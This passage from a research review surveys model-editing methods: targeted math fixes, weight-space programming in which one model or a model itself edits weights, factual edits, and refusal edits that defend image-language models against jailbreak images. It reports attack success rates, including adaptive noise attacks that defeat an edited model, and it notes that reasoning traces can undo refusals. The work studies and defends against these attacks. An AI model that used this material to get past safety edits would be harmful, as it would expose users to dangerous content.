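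Finding the right token mattered more. With the restriction in place, testing each token instead of taking the first difference added 1.8 to 8.5 points to the gain. The method therefore seems to work mainly because it trains the model at the token where the error occurs. This agrees with earlier evidence from fact editing that where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit.

The restriction could still be worthwhile if it protected other abilities. Prakash and colleagues tested this with MMLU, TriviaQA (general knowledge questions) and TruthfulQA. With well-chosen tokens, scores changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points both with and without the restriction. The only clear difference was with the cruder way of choosing tokens, when Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the restriction and 0.4 with it. So the restriction may sometimes prevent a larger loss, but training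 on a few hundred well-chosen tokens did little damage even without it. These tests do not cover conversation or refusals.

LoRA gained more on two of the four models. Its small gain on OLMo-2-7B may be due to poor settings, since the researchers tuned only its learning rate for each model. The two methods also used different training material, as LoRA learned from the training problems themselves and the other method learned from pairs of tokens.

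A more serious limit is that the training and test problems came from the same 100 templates. Each template is a word problem whose details can vary, and it supplied 26 problems for training, 4 for choosing the best version of the model and 20 for testing. A model that learned not to write "but no" in the problem about absent children would do better on all the test versions of that problem. The results don't show whether it would do better on a new kind of problem. Prakash and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for code or science. The method also needs tasks with answers that someone can check.

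### What the "mathematics weights" do

Math Neurosurgery, described earlier, looks for weights that matter for mathematics but not for general language, and multiplies them by a constant. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare English, German, French and Hindi in three models with one to eight billion weights. They translated the GSM8K problems and ran the search separately in each language.

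The search found the most mathematics weights in English, where the models were most accurate, and the fewest in Hindi, where they were least accurate. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, solved 34.0 per cent of the problems in English and 14.5 per cent in Hindi. The sets overlapped more than chance would produce, mainly in the middle layers, so the models seem to rely on some of the same weights across languages. Setting a random portion of these weights to zero lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the number removed, and no small group of weights was responsible for most of the effect.

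Multiplying the weights by 1.1 in the smallest model, or 1.01 in the others, generally improved mathematics scores and left other scores largely unchanged. Shomali and colleagues read the solutions that had become correct and found that the edit had mainly corrected arithmetic. The reasoning was mostly the same as before, and some steps were still missing. They suggest that the larger models gained so little because these models already calculate well.

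In one case, Shomali and colleagues removed a very small set of supposed mathematics weights from Qwen3-4B, and its English score rose considerably. The score rose because the model began to format its answers properly and follow the examples in its prompt more closely, not because it became better at mathematics. A higher score alone is therefore weak evidence of better mathematical ability. Prakash and colleagues aimed for a different kind of improvement, as most of the errors they saw were in logic.

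Other evidence suggests that mathematical ability depends on particular layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights to zero in one layer at a time, so that the layer passed on its input almost unchanged. They did this for the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and for three versions of each with different kinds of further training.

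Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, reduced mathematics accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. Qwen could still write fluently without layer 23. The critical layers were the same in all four versions, which suggests that further training improves mathematics without moving it elsewhere in the network. On TriviaQA, removing a layer from the middle of the model reduced accuracy by only 10 to 30 per cent.

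These layers may be less specialized for mathematics than the contrast with trivia suggests, because a mathematics solution has many steps and one error can ruin it. If removing a layer made each step 10 per cent less likely to be right, a one-step trivia answer would be right 10 per cent less often, but a ten-step solution would be right about 65 per cent less often (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35).

Even if the layers are specialized, removing them shows only that the model depends on them, not that strengthening them would help. Nepal and colleagues did not try to improve a model this way.

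### Large gains from ending repetition

The largest reported gains in mathematics come from weight-space programming, in which a strong language model examines a smaller model's weights and edits them without gradient steps. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

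*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that the small model had an unusual tendency to repeat the same few lines while reasoning, and that 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without a result. After the edit, 33 per cent did.

To find the cause, Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with useful reasoning and one with a repetitive version of it. It subtracted the average internal vector for the useful texts from the average for the repetitive ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "loop direction", *u*. The edit changes a column *w* in the last matrix of a feed-forward layer to

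*w* − *α*(*u*ᵀ*w*)*u*

With *α* = 1, the column no longer pushes the model towards repetition. With *α* = 6, a column that pushed towards repetition pushes away from it five times as hard. Astra tried several versions on training problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on training problems, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Random direction | 12.5 |
| Every column, *α* = 1 | 33 |
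| Every column, *α* = 3 | 48 |
| 64 columns in each layer, *α* = 6 | 55 |

The direction mattered, since a random one did almost nothing. But Barry showed that much of Astra's eight-hour search for columns and strengths was unnecessary. He collected the keys from repetitive and useful passages, then used a standard optimization method to find the smallest change that would push the repetitive keys away from *u* while barely moving the useful ones. His edit changed about 16,000 weights and scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with about 130,000 weights and 50.9 per cent for Astra's. The keys from useful passages protect text that the edit should leave alone, as the covariance matrix does in MEMIT.

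Other edits to the same model also worked. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. Claude changed how the model turns its final vector into token scores by making the model's choices more random and adjusting the scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends its reasoning. The added randomness alone produced about a third of the gain, bringing the score to between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports a score of 39.0 per cent after training 140 weights, under a limit of only 4,096 tokens.

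The edits to Qwen seem to have uncovered mathematical ability that repetition had hidden, rather than added new ability. If they had added ability, they should also have helped a model that doesn't get stuck. Takehi and colleagues and Kundu both tried this with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, and neither could improve it. In Kundu's test the score changed by −0.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.9 to 0.2. The repair to Qwen is still useful, and it carried over to other tasks. Astra's edit raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, from 21 to 62 per cent.

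ThinkEdit, which a later section covers, instead edits attention heads to make a model's reasoning longer.

### Models that edit their own weights

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B propose edits to its own weights. The model receives a list of 318 groups of weights, picks one or two, reads some of their values and statistics, and proposes a simple operation, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A separate program applies the edit to a copy and tests it on two batches of practice problems. If the copy solves enough more problems in total than the current model and does no worse on either batch, it replaces the current model and proposes the next edit.

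| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | GSM8K, per cent | MATH-500, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Typical self-editing run (average) | 36.5 | 14.7 |
| Best self-edited model | 62.2 | 32.2 |
| Best single random edit | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra's best edit | 66.9 | 49.5 |

The researchers chose the runs behind the averages in advance, so the averages reflect the method's usual results better than the best models do. One model reached 24.2 per cent on MATH-500 with only 16 numbers changed, which control how quickly the effect of earlier text fades in the first layer.

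The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. Of 11,580 proposals, 69 per cent were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the prompt. The program kept only 12 per cent of the valid ones. When the list showed the layers in order, 62 per cent of valid edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9 per cent when the list was shuffled. The model's explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from the end of an answer to a practice problem.

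Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed edits at random. With the shuffled list, the best random run scored 32.8 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above the best self-editing run at 31.9. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3 per cent while random search found no improvement in the same number of tries, so the model's proposals were somewhat better than random. They did not run random search with the ordered list, which produced most of the best models, so it is unclear whether self-editing with that list does better than chance.

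Most of the gains again come from reducing repetition. The unedited model failed to finish about 90 per cent of problems, and nearly all the problems it solved only after an edit were among these. Almost any change that stopped the repetition would raise the score. Ling and colleagues tested only mathematics, so the effects of these edits on other abilities are unknown.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let four Qwen3.5 models edit their own weights, giving them their graded answers and a limited number of test runs. The 27-billion-weight model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. That edit came from one of eight sessions, and in five of the eight the model withdrew its edit after testing it. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

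The larger model started from a much higher score, so it had less to gain from a simple repair. But Fan and colleagues had asked for an edit that would reduce the number of answers lost to failures such as running out of tokens, and the successful edits did so. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a sentence 549 times.

### Medicine, science and code

An edit that improves a specialist skill should help that skill more than an edit made for another purpose. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, provide data for this comparison. They asked GPT-6 Astra to edit two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, aiming each edit at one of seven tests. Astra could run the smaller model up to 50 times on practice questions, and could choose to keep the original weights. An asterisk marks the cases where it kept them, and in those cases the second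 score is for an edit it rejected.

| Test | 0.8 billion weights, per cent | 9 billion weights, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.6 → 10.8* | 34.6 → 33.5* |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 25.3 → 29.7 | 80.1 → 81.1* |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 1.4 → 18.5 | 72.5 → 75.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 3.1 |

Scores in medicine did not improve. The smaller model's test score was about what guessing would give on questions with ten options, both before and after the edit. On practice questions, the best edit had appeared to raise the score from 32.8 to 50.0 per cent, but Astra tried many edits on small sets of questions, so some were bound to look good by luck. The same thing happened in programming, where the smaller model's practice score rose from 11 to 50 per cent but it solved none of the test problems. The larger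 model's gain in programming is consistent with solving two problems out of 65 instead of one.

The clearest gain was on SciBench, but the models probably did not get better at science. In the smaller model, an edit that Astra had made for mathematics raised the SciBench score to 21.5 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for the edit made for SciBench. In the larger model, an edit made for following instructions raised the score to 75.7 per cent, and the SciBench edit raised it to 75.5 per cent. The SciBench edit also improved instruction-following slightly more than the edit made for that purpose. One would expect these results if the edits mostly helped the models finish their answers or present them properly.

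The larger model also had less room to improve. It already solved 97.7 per cent of MATH-500, and Astra found no mathematics edit worth keeping. Across all the experiments, Astra kept the original weights in 6 of 16 searches. Results varied a lot even for the same model and test. Three searches for a mathematics edit to the smaller model produced gains of 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. The most successful edit changed about 1,000 weights and the least successful changed about a million.

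Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Edits Without Abilities*. They found that edits to a small model that takes images changed how it wrote but gave it no new skills.

### Knowing a subject's facts and being good at it

Specialist work also depends on facts, which are closer to what editing was designed for. An edit could update a medical model with a drug's new maximum dose, but deciding whether a patient with kidney disease should take the drug requires combining that dose with many other facts. A higher score on questions about the dose wouldn't show that the model makes such decisions better.

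In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how editing a fact in biology, physics, economics or history affects a model's other knowledge. They arranged each subject as a hierarchy, from broad concepts to details. For example, "What is the DNA double helix?" is a broad question, and "When did scientists discover it?" is a detailed one. They edited 13 models, with 1 to 123 billion weights, using AlphaEdit and 1 to 10,000 training examples. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the new fact, its reverse, other facts that depended on it, and unrelated subjects. For comparison, they also replaced old facts with new ones using an unlearning method, which normally removes knowledge.

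In tests with open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues found unintended changes to related knowledge in 35 per cent of cases after editing and 15 per cent after unlearning. Edited models contradicted themselves in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent after unlearning, and got worse at unrelated tasks in 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent. A specialist model that contradicted itself could give a drug's new maximum dose in answer to one question and the old one in answer to another. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether unintended changes are worse for broad concepts or for details, so it doesn't establish which are safer to edit.

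The edits also didn't work very well. Many scores on the edited knowledge were between 20 and 35 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25 per cent. With ten training examples, Llama-3-8B scored 25 per cent after editing and 16.7 per cent after LoRA. The old answer was among the options, so a model that still preferred it would score below 25 per cent. A rise to that level could mean that the edit had weakened the old answer without establishing the new one.

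Models' knowledge of history was the hardest to update, and sometimes barely changed even with thousands of examples. Accuracy in economics reached 50 to 60 per cent, but models then did worse on other subjects. A method that works on general facts may therefore work less well in a particular profession, so developers would need to test it there.

None of this measures skill in the four subjects, because the questions test only whether a model has learned particular facts and kept others. The biology results therefore don't support Fang and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaEdit could improve a model's biochemistry. There is even less evidence on law. Luo and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to law and medicine, but they made no edits in either. They also give law as an example of an unrelated subject on which to check for damage. Hu and colleagues did not include a legal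 test.

An edit for legal or medical skill would also have to do better than the alternatives. Retrieval, the main alternative for facts, beat weight edits by a wide margin on questions about events. The main alternative for skills is ordinary training, and a standard LoRA run improved mathematics more than Prakash and colleagues' targeted edit did on half of the models they tested.

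## Editing models that take images as well as text

Most of the edits described so far changed how a model handles text, but many models now take images too, which gives attackers more ways to present a harmful request. In one set of tests, edits made several of these models refuse nearly all the image attacks. But tests of factual edits found that edited models often respond to the wording of a question and ignore the picture. A similar fault in a refusal edit could go unnoticed.

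### How a picture reaches the language model

A typical model that takes both images and text has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, turns each picture into 576 image vectors.

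Inside the language model, an image token has a key and a value just as a word does, so the same editing formulas apply. Choosing the right key is harder, because a request about a bomb may contain the word "bomb", a picture of the written word, or a photograph of a bomb. These can produce different keys, so an edit to one may not affect the others. In a photograph, the harmful content may also be spread over many tokens.

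Token order causes another difficulty. In the models that Wang and colleagues describe in *EVA*, image tokens come before the text, and each token can normally use information only from earlier tokens. An image token's key is therefore the same whether the user asks how to build the bomb in the picture or which museum displays it. An edit to that key affects both questions, and later layers have to distinguish them.

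### Choosing which image token to edit

EVA's text edits, covered earlier, tie harmful words to a refusal. For models that also take images, EVA makes a picture for each harmful request by combining a scene from an image generator with an image of the harmful words. It gives the model this picture with several sentences that contain the harmful word. For each sentence, it records the attention weight from the word to every image token, which measures how much the word draws on that token. It then averages these weights over the sentences and picks the image token with the highest average.

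Then, as it does for a word, the editor calculates a value that makes the model refuse. A single least-squares update writes the keys and values for both words and images. The best layers to edit in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B were the ones already known from their text-only counterparts.

The choice of token matters a great deal. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the editor used different methods to choose one image token. MM-Vet-v2 tests general ability with open-ended questions about pictures.

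| Image token edited | Attack success, per cent | MM-Vet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 51 | 56.9 |
| Random | 0 | 10.4 |
| Always the first | 0 | 12.1 |
| Key nearest to the harmful word's key | 8 | 54.4 |
| Key pointing most nearly the same way as the word's | 5 | 55.2 |
| Most influence on a compliant reply | 2 | 56.0 |
| Most attention from the harmful word | 0 | 55.5 |

Editing a random token stopped every attack but ruined the model. The last two methods gave similar results, though the attention method needs less computation.

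Editing more tokens was also harmful. On InternVL3.5-8B, editing one token cut attack success from 48 to 3 per cent and left the MM-Vet-v2 score almost unchanged (69.1 before, 69.3 after). With two tokens, attack success fell to 1 per cent, but the score dropped to 45.4. With three, attack success fell to zero and the score to 19.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to over-refusal, but they did not count refusals, and incoherent text would also lower the scores.

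The covariance matrix *C* may be part of the reason. EVA computes it from Wikipedia text, which contains no image tokens, so the formula does little to protect keys that only pictures produce. If an edited token shows ordinary background, the edit could change how the model processes similar background in many harmless pictures. Computing *C* from pictures as well would test this explanation.

### Results against image attacks

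MM-SafetyBench moves the key phrase of a harmful request from the text to the image, where it appears as a scene, as writing, or as both. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed against the unedited model, the model with only text keys edited, and the model with both text and image keys edited.

| Model | Scene | Writing | Scene and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13 → 9 → 3 | 12 → 8 → 0 | 37 → 33 → 13 |
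| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11 → 4 → 1 | 40 → 19 → 0 | 51 → 22 → 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14 → 5 → 3 | 48 → 14 → 6 | 48 → 9 → 3 |

The text edit alone stopped more than half of the combined attacks on Qwen and InternVL, so these models seem to process harmful content in pictures partly the same way they process harmful words. The text edit had little effect on LLaVA. Adding the image keys helped in every case.

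Wang and colleagues also used three other attacks, each with four sets of harmful requests. One writes the request into a picture, another hides the harm in a scene, and the third adds specially calculated noise to a picture. Success rates on the unedited models ranged from 3 to 83 per cent. They were at most 21 per cent after the text edit and at most 2 per cent after the full edit.

VLGuard, a safety fine-tuning method, was nearly as effective as EVA. On InternVL, attacks succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time on average after VLGuard and 0.9 per cent after EVA. EVA used 200 training examples, while VLGuard used 2,977.

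Most of these attacks use fixed pictures that don't depend on the model. Only the noise attack can adapt to an edit, and the researchers could run the adapted version reliably only on LLaVA. Before the edit, the noise attack succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time on LLaVA. Pictures made for the unedited model never worked on the edited one, but new pictures made for the edited model succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time. The zero success rates for the other two models came from pictures made for LLaVA, so they are weak evidence about attacks that target those models directly.

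#### Scenes and writing

In another experiment, the researchers calculated edits from scenes alone or from writing alone. On Qwen, the edit from writing stopped all the writing attacks but only cut the success rate of scene attacks from 11 to 10 per cent. The edit from scenes stopped all the scene attacks and cut the success rate of writing attacks from 40 to 18 per cent.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that EVA targets specific harmful content. The first result supports their interpretation, but the second could also reflect a general tendency to refuse, as with EVA's text edits.

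The other content in the picture also affected the results. On InternVL, 36 per cent of writing attacks still succeeded after an edit based on scenes alone. Only 17 per cent succeeded when the pictures used for the edit also contained writing, even though the editor could still pick only tokens from the scene.

### General abilities after a safety edit

The next table shows scores on three tests of general ability, again in the order unedited, text keys only, and both. MMMU asks university-level questions about pictures, and MMStar uses multiple-choice questions that should be impossible to answer without the picture.

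| Model | MM-Vet-v2 | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.5 → 28.6 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 33.3 → 33.4 | 32.5 → 27.3 → 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.9 → 55.7 → 55.5 | 49.9 → 49.6 → 48.2 | 60.1 → 61.1 → 60.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.1 → 69.0 → 69.3 | 57.6 → 57.0 → 57.6 | 68.3 → 67.6 → 67.5 |

The full edit never lowered a score by more than 1.7 points, which could be chance. VLGuard lowered Qwen's MM-Vet-v2 score much more, to 46.6, though Qwen scored two points higher on MMMU with VLGuard than with EVA. LLaVA's results are less informative because, even before the edit, its MMMU and MMStar scores were not far above guessing.

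These scores make it unlikely that the edited models refuse most questions about pictures. They don't show how the models respond to harmless pictures that look dangerous, such as a photo of a kitchen knife or an explosives warning sign.

### Edits that ignore the picture

General tests can miss errors that an edit introduces, as factual edits show. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that teaches a model that a boy in a picture is wearing black shoes. The edited model still answers "black" when it is given a different picture, in which the shoes are yellow, or no picture at all.

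Earlier locality tests used random questions, either with their own pictures or with none. Han and colleagues instead mixed the edited question and picture with similar and unrelated ones. They made one edit at a time and counted how often the model gave the edited answer where it shouldn't. The table compares MEND, one of the editors tested earlier on text, with their modified version.

| Question and picture | BLIP2-OPT: MEND | Modified | MiniGPT-4: MEND | Modified |
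|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 93% | 52% | 97% | 38% |
| Edited question, no picture | 96% | 63% | 92% | 24% |
| Edited question, similar picture | 94% | 75% | 99% | 48% |
| Similar question, edited picture | 99% | 64% | 98% | 36% |

After being edited with MEND, BLIP2-OPT had mostly learned to answer a question without using the image. Yet MEND scored almost perfectly on the usual measures, with a reliability of 99.9 per cent and 99 per cent of unrelated text answers left unchanged.

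The effect varied with the dataset. On a second dataset, the edited BLIP2-OPT gave the edited answer less than 1 per cent of the time without a picture, but still 87 per cent of the time with an unrelated one.

Han and colleagues call this "transient blindness", although they did not show that the effect is temporary. They traced which tokens contributed most to each answer and found that MEND reduced the contribution of image tokens in the last three layers of the language model, which were the layers edited. MEND changed how the model processed text much more than how it processed images.

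Their modified version penalizes changes to the model's output when the edited question appears with an unrelated picture or no picture, and when a similar question appears with its own picture. The first two rows of the table therefore test situations like those used in training. The last two rows are a harder test. The improvement there was also large, but BLIP2-OPT still gave the edited answer in most cases. Reliability fell only slightly, to 98.5 per cent.

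### Medical images

If a doctor corrects a medical model that missed a tumour in one scan, the model should recognize similar tumours in other patients without reporting tumours in healthy ones. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) presents ten tests of this kind, built from 1,398 medical images and 16,276 questions.

The table gives some of the results for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. The score is the percentage of wrong answers that became right on tests where the edit should carry over, and the percentage of right answers that stayed right on tests where it should not. BalancEdit stores each edit separately and uses it only when a new input is close enough to the edited one.

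| Test | LoRA, one edit | LoRA, many edits | BalancEdit, one edit | BalancEdit, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question and image | 100 | 96 | 100 | 60 |
| Should carry over: same question, other images of the same finding | 98 | 95 | 82 | 63 |
| Should carry over: the edited finding alongside others | 63 | 68 | 31 | 23 |
| Should stay the same: same question, unrelated images | 40 | 46 | 59 | 42 |
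| Should stay the same: different questions about the image | 65 | 3 | 88 | 71 |
| Should stay the same: other findings in the same image | 29 | 35 | 29 | 47 |

A single LoRA edit corrected nearly all the mistakes on other images of the same finding. But the model also lost 60 per cent of its right answers to the same question about unrelated images, and 71 per cent of its right answers about other findings in the same image. A model that gave its new answer for almost any image would show the same pattern. BalancEdit preserved somewhat more right answers on unrelated images but corrected fewer mistakes on other images of the same finding. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, the largest medical model tested, kept more of its right answers, but still lost about a third of those on unrelated images after one edit with either method.

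These researchers also avoided teacher forcing, which they say existing editing software uses. MEND corrected 18 to 27 per cent of the edited mistakes in their four medical models, whereas Han and colleagues reported 99.9 per cent with settings from such software. The models and questions differed, but the gap resembles the one Yang and colleagues found for text.

### Separate edits for text and images

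In *DualEdit*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best place to edit each kind of input. On BLIP2-OPT, changing the text vectors in one layer gave a reliability of about 98 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the image vectors. But changing the text vectors also altered between 8 and 15 per cent of text-only answers, while changing the image vectors altered none.

Like ToxEdit, DualEdit leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It adds small networks, called adapters, that change text vectors at layer 16 and image vectors at layer 19. A gate compares the vector for the prompt's last token with the one from the edited example, and the adapters act only if the two are similar enough.

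Editing both kinds of input helped most on image captions, where reliability was 82.6 per cent for text alone, 94.0 for images alone and 96.9 for both. On questions about pictures, the figures were 97.8, 95.9 and 98.3. The gate made the bigger difference to locality. The model kept 72.0 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions about unrelated pictures without the gate, and 99.9 per cent with it.

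That test is easy for a gate because both the question and the picture are new. Shi and colleagues did not test the edited question with an unrelated picture, where the last token's vector might still resemble the edited one.

Results for BalancEdit, which uses a similar gate, suggest that this could be a serious problem. Zhu and colleagues found that, at one setting in LLaVA-Med, the edit was active for 35 per cent of unrelated images paired with the same question, but for only 24 per cent of images that showed the edited finding. In BioMed-Qwen, the figures at that setting were 96 and 68 per cent. The two sets of images came from different edits, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gate was clearly poor at recognizing the finding. The researchers attribute this to the models' vectors for different medical images, which all point in similar directions, with an average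 cosine similarity of about 0.8.

### A hundred edits in a row

Even successful edits can spread too little or too far. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined successful edits to LLaVA-1.5 made with M-ORE, an editor for multimodal models. Of these edits, 28.6 per cent failed to carry over properly to reworded questions or altered pictures, 7.2 per cent affected unrelated inputs, and 2.0 per cent did both.

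Their own method, ScopeEdit, splits each weight change into two parts that use perpendicular directions. One part uses the text and is always active. The other links text and image, and the editor multiplies it by

σ(*β*(cos − *τ*)) × (shorter length / longer length)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the text and image keys, the lengths are those of the two keys, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants *τ* and *β* set where and how sharply this part switches on. The edit therefore links text and images strongly only if their keys are similar in direction and length. ScopeEdit also records the keys of earlier edits and makes smaller changes in directions those edits have already used.

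The table shows scores on LLaVA-1.5 after 100 edits to answers about pictures.

| Method | Reliability | Reworded questions | Altered pictures | Locality, text | Locality, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 75.3 | 61.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 71.3 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 88.5 | 77.7 |
| M-ORE | 93.5 | 90.2 | 80.8 | 96.1 | 90.0 |
| ScopeEdit | 92.5 | 96.1 | 84.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 |

MEND failed almost completely, as it had on text. AlphaEdit did not collapse, but it was much less reliable than the two methods designed for image models, even though its protected set included pictures. It also took 88 seconds per edit, compared with about one second for ScopeEdit.

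In a test on image captions, leaving the second part of ScopeEdit always on, instead of letting the gate control it, raised the score on altered pictures from 86.5 to 89.8 but lowered locality on pictures from 91.6 to 89.8.

Locality was far worse on VLKEB, a dataset of more realistic pictures and facts. ScopeEdit's locality score for pictures on LLaVA-1.5 was 53.1 after one edit and 51.2 after 100. On BLIP2-OPT, it fell from 13.5 to 10.5. Nearly all the loss occurred with the first edit, so a method can be stable over a long sequence of edits and still disturb many answers from the start.

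### What refusal edits still need to be tested on

A model is sometimes right to ignore the picture when deciding whether to refuse. For example, it should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions whatever picture comes with it. In other cases, the right response depends on the picture, the question or both, as in these invented examples.

| Question | Picture | Right response |
|---|---|---|
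| "How do I make a pipe bomb?" | A cake | Refuse |
| "How do I make this?" | A pipe bomb | Refuse |
| "How do I make this?" | A cake | Give a recipe |
| "Which war was this used in?" | An old bomb in a museum | Answer |

The attacks used to test EVA cover the first two cases. An edit tied too closely to the question would fail the third, and one tied too closely to an image token would fail the fourth. The factual results suggest that both failures are possible, but none of these five studies tested refusal edits on such matched sets.

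Wang and colleagues also did not report how well their edited image models resist text-only jailbreaks, or whether the models keep their abilities in text-only conversation and mathematics. They present EVA as suitable for repeated updates, but their image results don't include a sequence of safety edits. The longer sequences in the other studies contained only factual edits, and none of those studies measured refusals. It is therefore unknown whether harmless edits weaken the safety of image models, as AlphaEdit's edits did in a text model. None of the five studies used null-space projection to protect a model's handling of harmless pictures during a refusal edit. In models that reason about a picture before answering, which the next section covers, an edit could also fail during the reasoning.

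## Editing models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model works through a request in writing before it answers, and this reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Developers train models to reason this way because it improves their mathematics and coding, but it also makes edits less dependable. Most edits are designed to make a particular answer likely immediately after the prompt. In a reasoning model, the words immediately after the prompt belong to the trace, and later parts of the trace can cast doubt on them.

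### How a trace can undo an edit

A ROME edit changes a layer's output at the end of the subject's name. Later tokens can still draw on the changed vector through the attention heads, so the edit can keep affecting the text as the model writes. But they also draw on everything the model has written since, including related facts that nobody edited, and the model could stop using the new fact in any sentence. If each of 20 sentences carried an independent 5 per cent risk of this, the model would still be using the new fact when it reached the answer only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

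Ren and colleagues give examples from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to reason using the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1. One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth. The reasoning trace began "Dagobert?" and continued "Wait, no". It then described Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and the model answered Clovis I instead of Dagobert or the true answer, Oedipus. Dagobert was a Frankish king, so the edit seems to have shifted the reasoning towards Frankish kings without making the model give the new answer.

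In another case, the edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis to "Hornax". The model's reasoning reconciled this with the original fact by treating Hornax as the name of the star, and the model answered Hercules. After an edit about the name of Kanye West's child, the model invented a film role for West and began answering a question about that instead.

These edits all inserted false facts, which the model had good reason to reject. A true correction might hold up better if it agreed with the model's other knowledge. But news of a recent event usually contradicts what a model learned earlier, so checking it against that knowledge would lead the model back to the outdated answer. The examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

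Refusal edits could fail in a similar way. EVA and DELMAN aim to make a model give a fixed refusal sentence right after the prompt. A reasoning model would write this sentence in its trace and might then reconsider and comply. It could also write out harmful instructions in its trace and refuse only in the answer. Anyone running an open model can read the trace, so a safety test has to score both the trace and the answer.

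### Factual edits to a reasoning model

Ren and colleagues repeated their ZsRE tests on the reasoning model. The table compares its reliability with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size.

| Method | Ordinary model, one edit | Reasoning model, one edit | Reasoning model, full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 | 36 | 1 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 43 | 46 |
| MEND | 18 | 36 | 0 |

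ROME and AlphaEdit worked about half as often on the reasoning model, though MEND did better there. The reasoning model could write at most 1,024 tokens, so some traces may have ended before reaching an answer. The limit can't explain most of the failures, because retrieval reached 85 per cent for single edits and 90 per cent for the sequence under the same limit.

After the sequence of edits, AlphaEdit's average over reliability, generalization, locality and portability was 24.16 on the reasoning model and 35.48 on the ordinary one. These figures may not be comparable, because the ordinary model's score comes from the full dataset, while the reasoning model's scores are nearly all round numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 facts. AlphaEdit's average on the ordinary model was about 43 after 50 edits and about 45 after 200, so a fairer comparison would probably show a larger gap. But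 on the other dataset of false facts, the averages were almost identical, 16.3 for the reasoning model and 16.4 for the ordinary one.

Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may store knowledge in a more distributed way and depend more on long stretches of context. Their tests don't distinguish these explanations from the simpler one that the reasoning a model generates before answering overrides the edit.

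The effect on mathematics depended much more on the method. The next table gives the reasoning model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions.

| Number of edits | ROME | RECT | AlphaEdit | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 53.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 | 53.1 | 0 |

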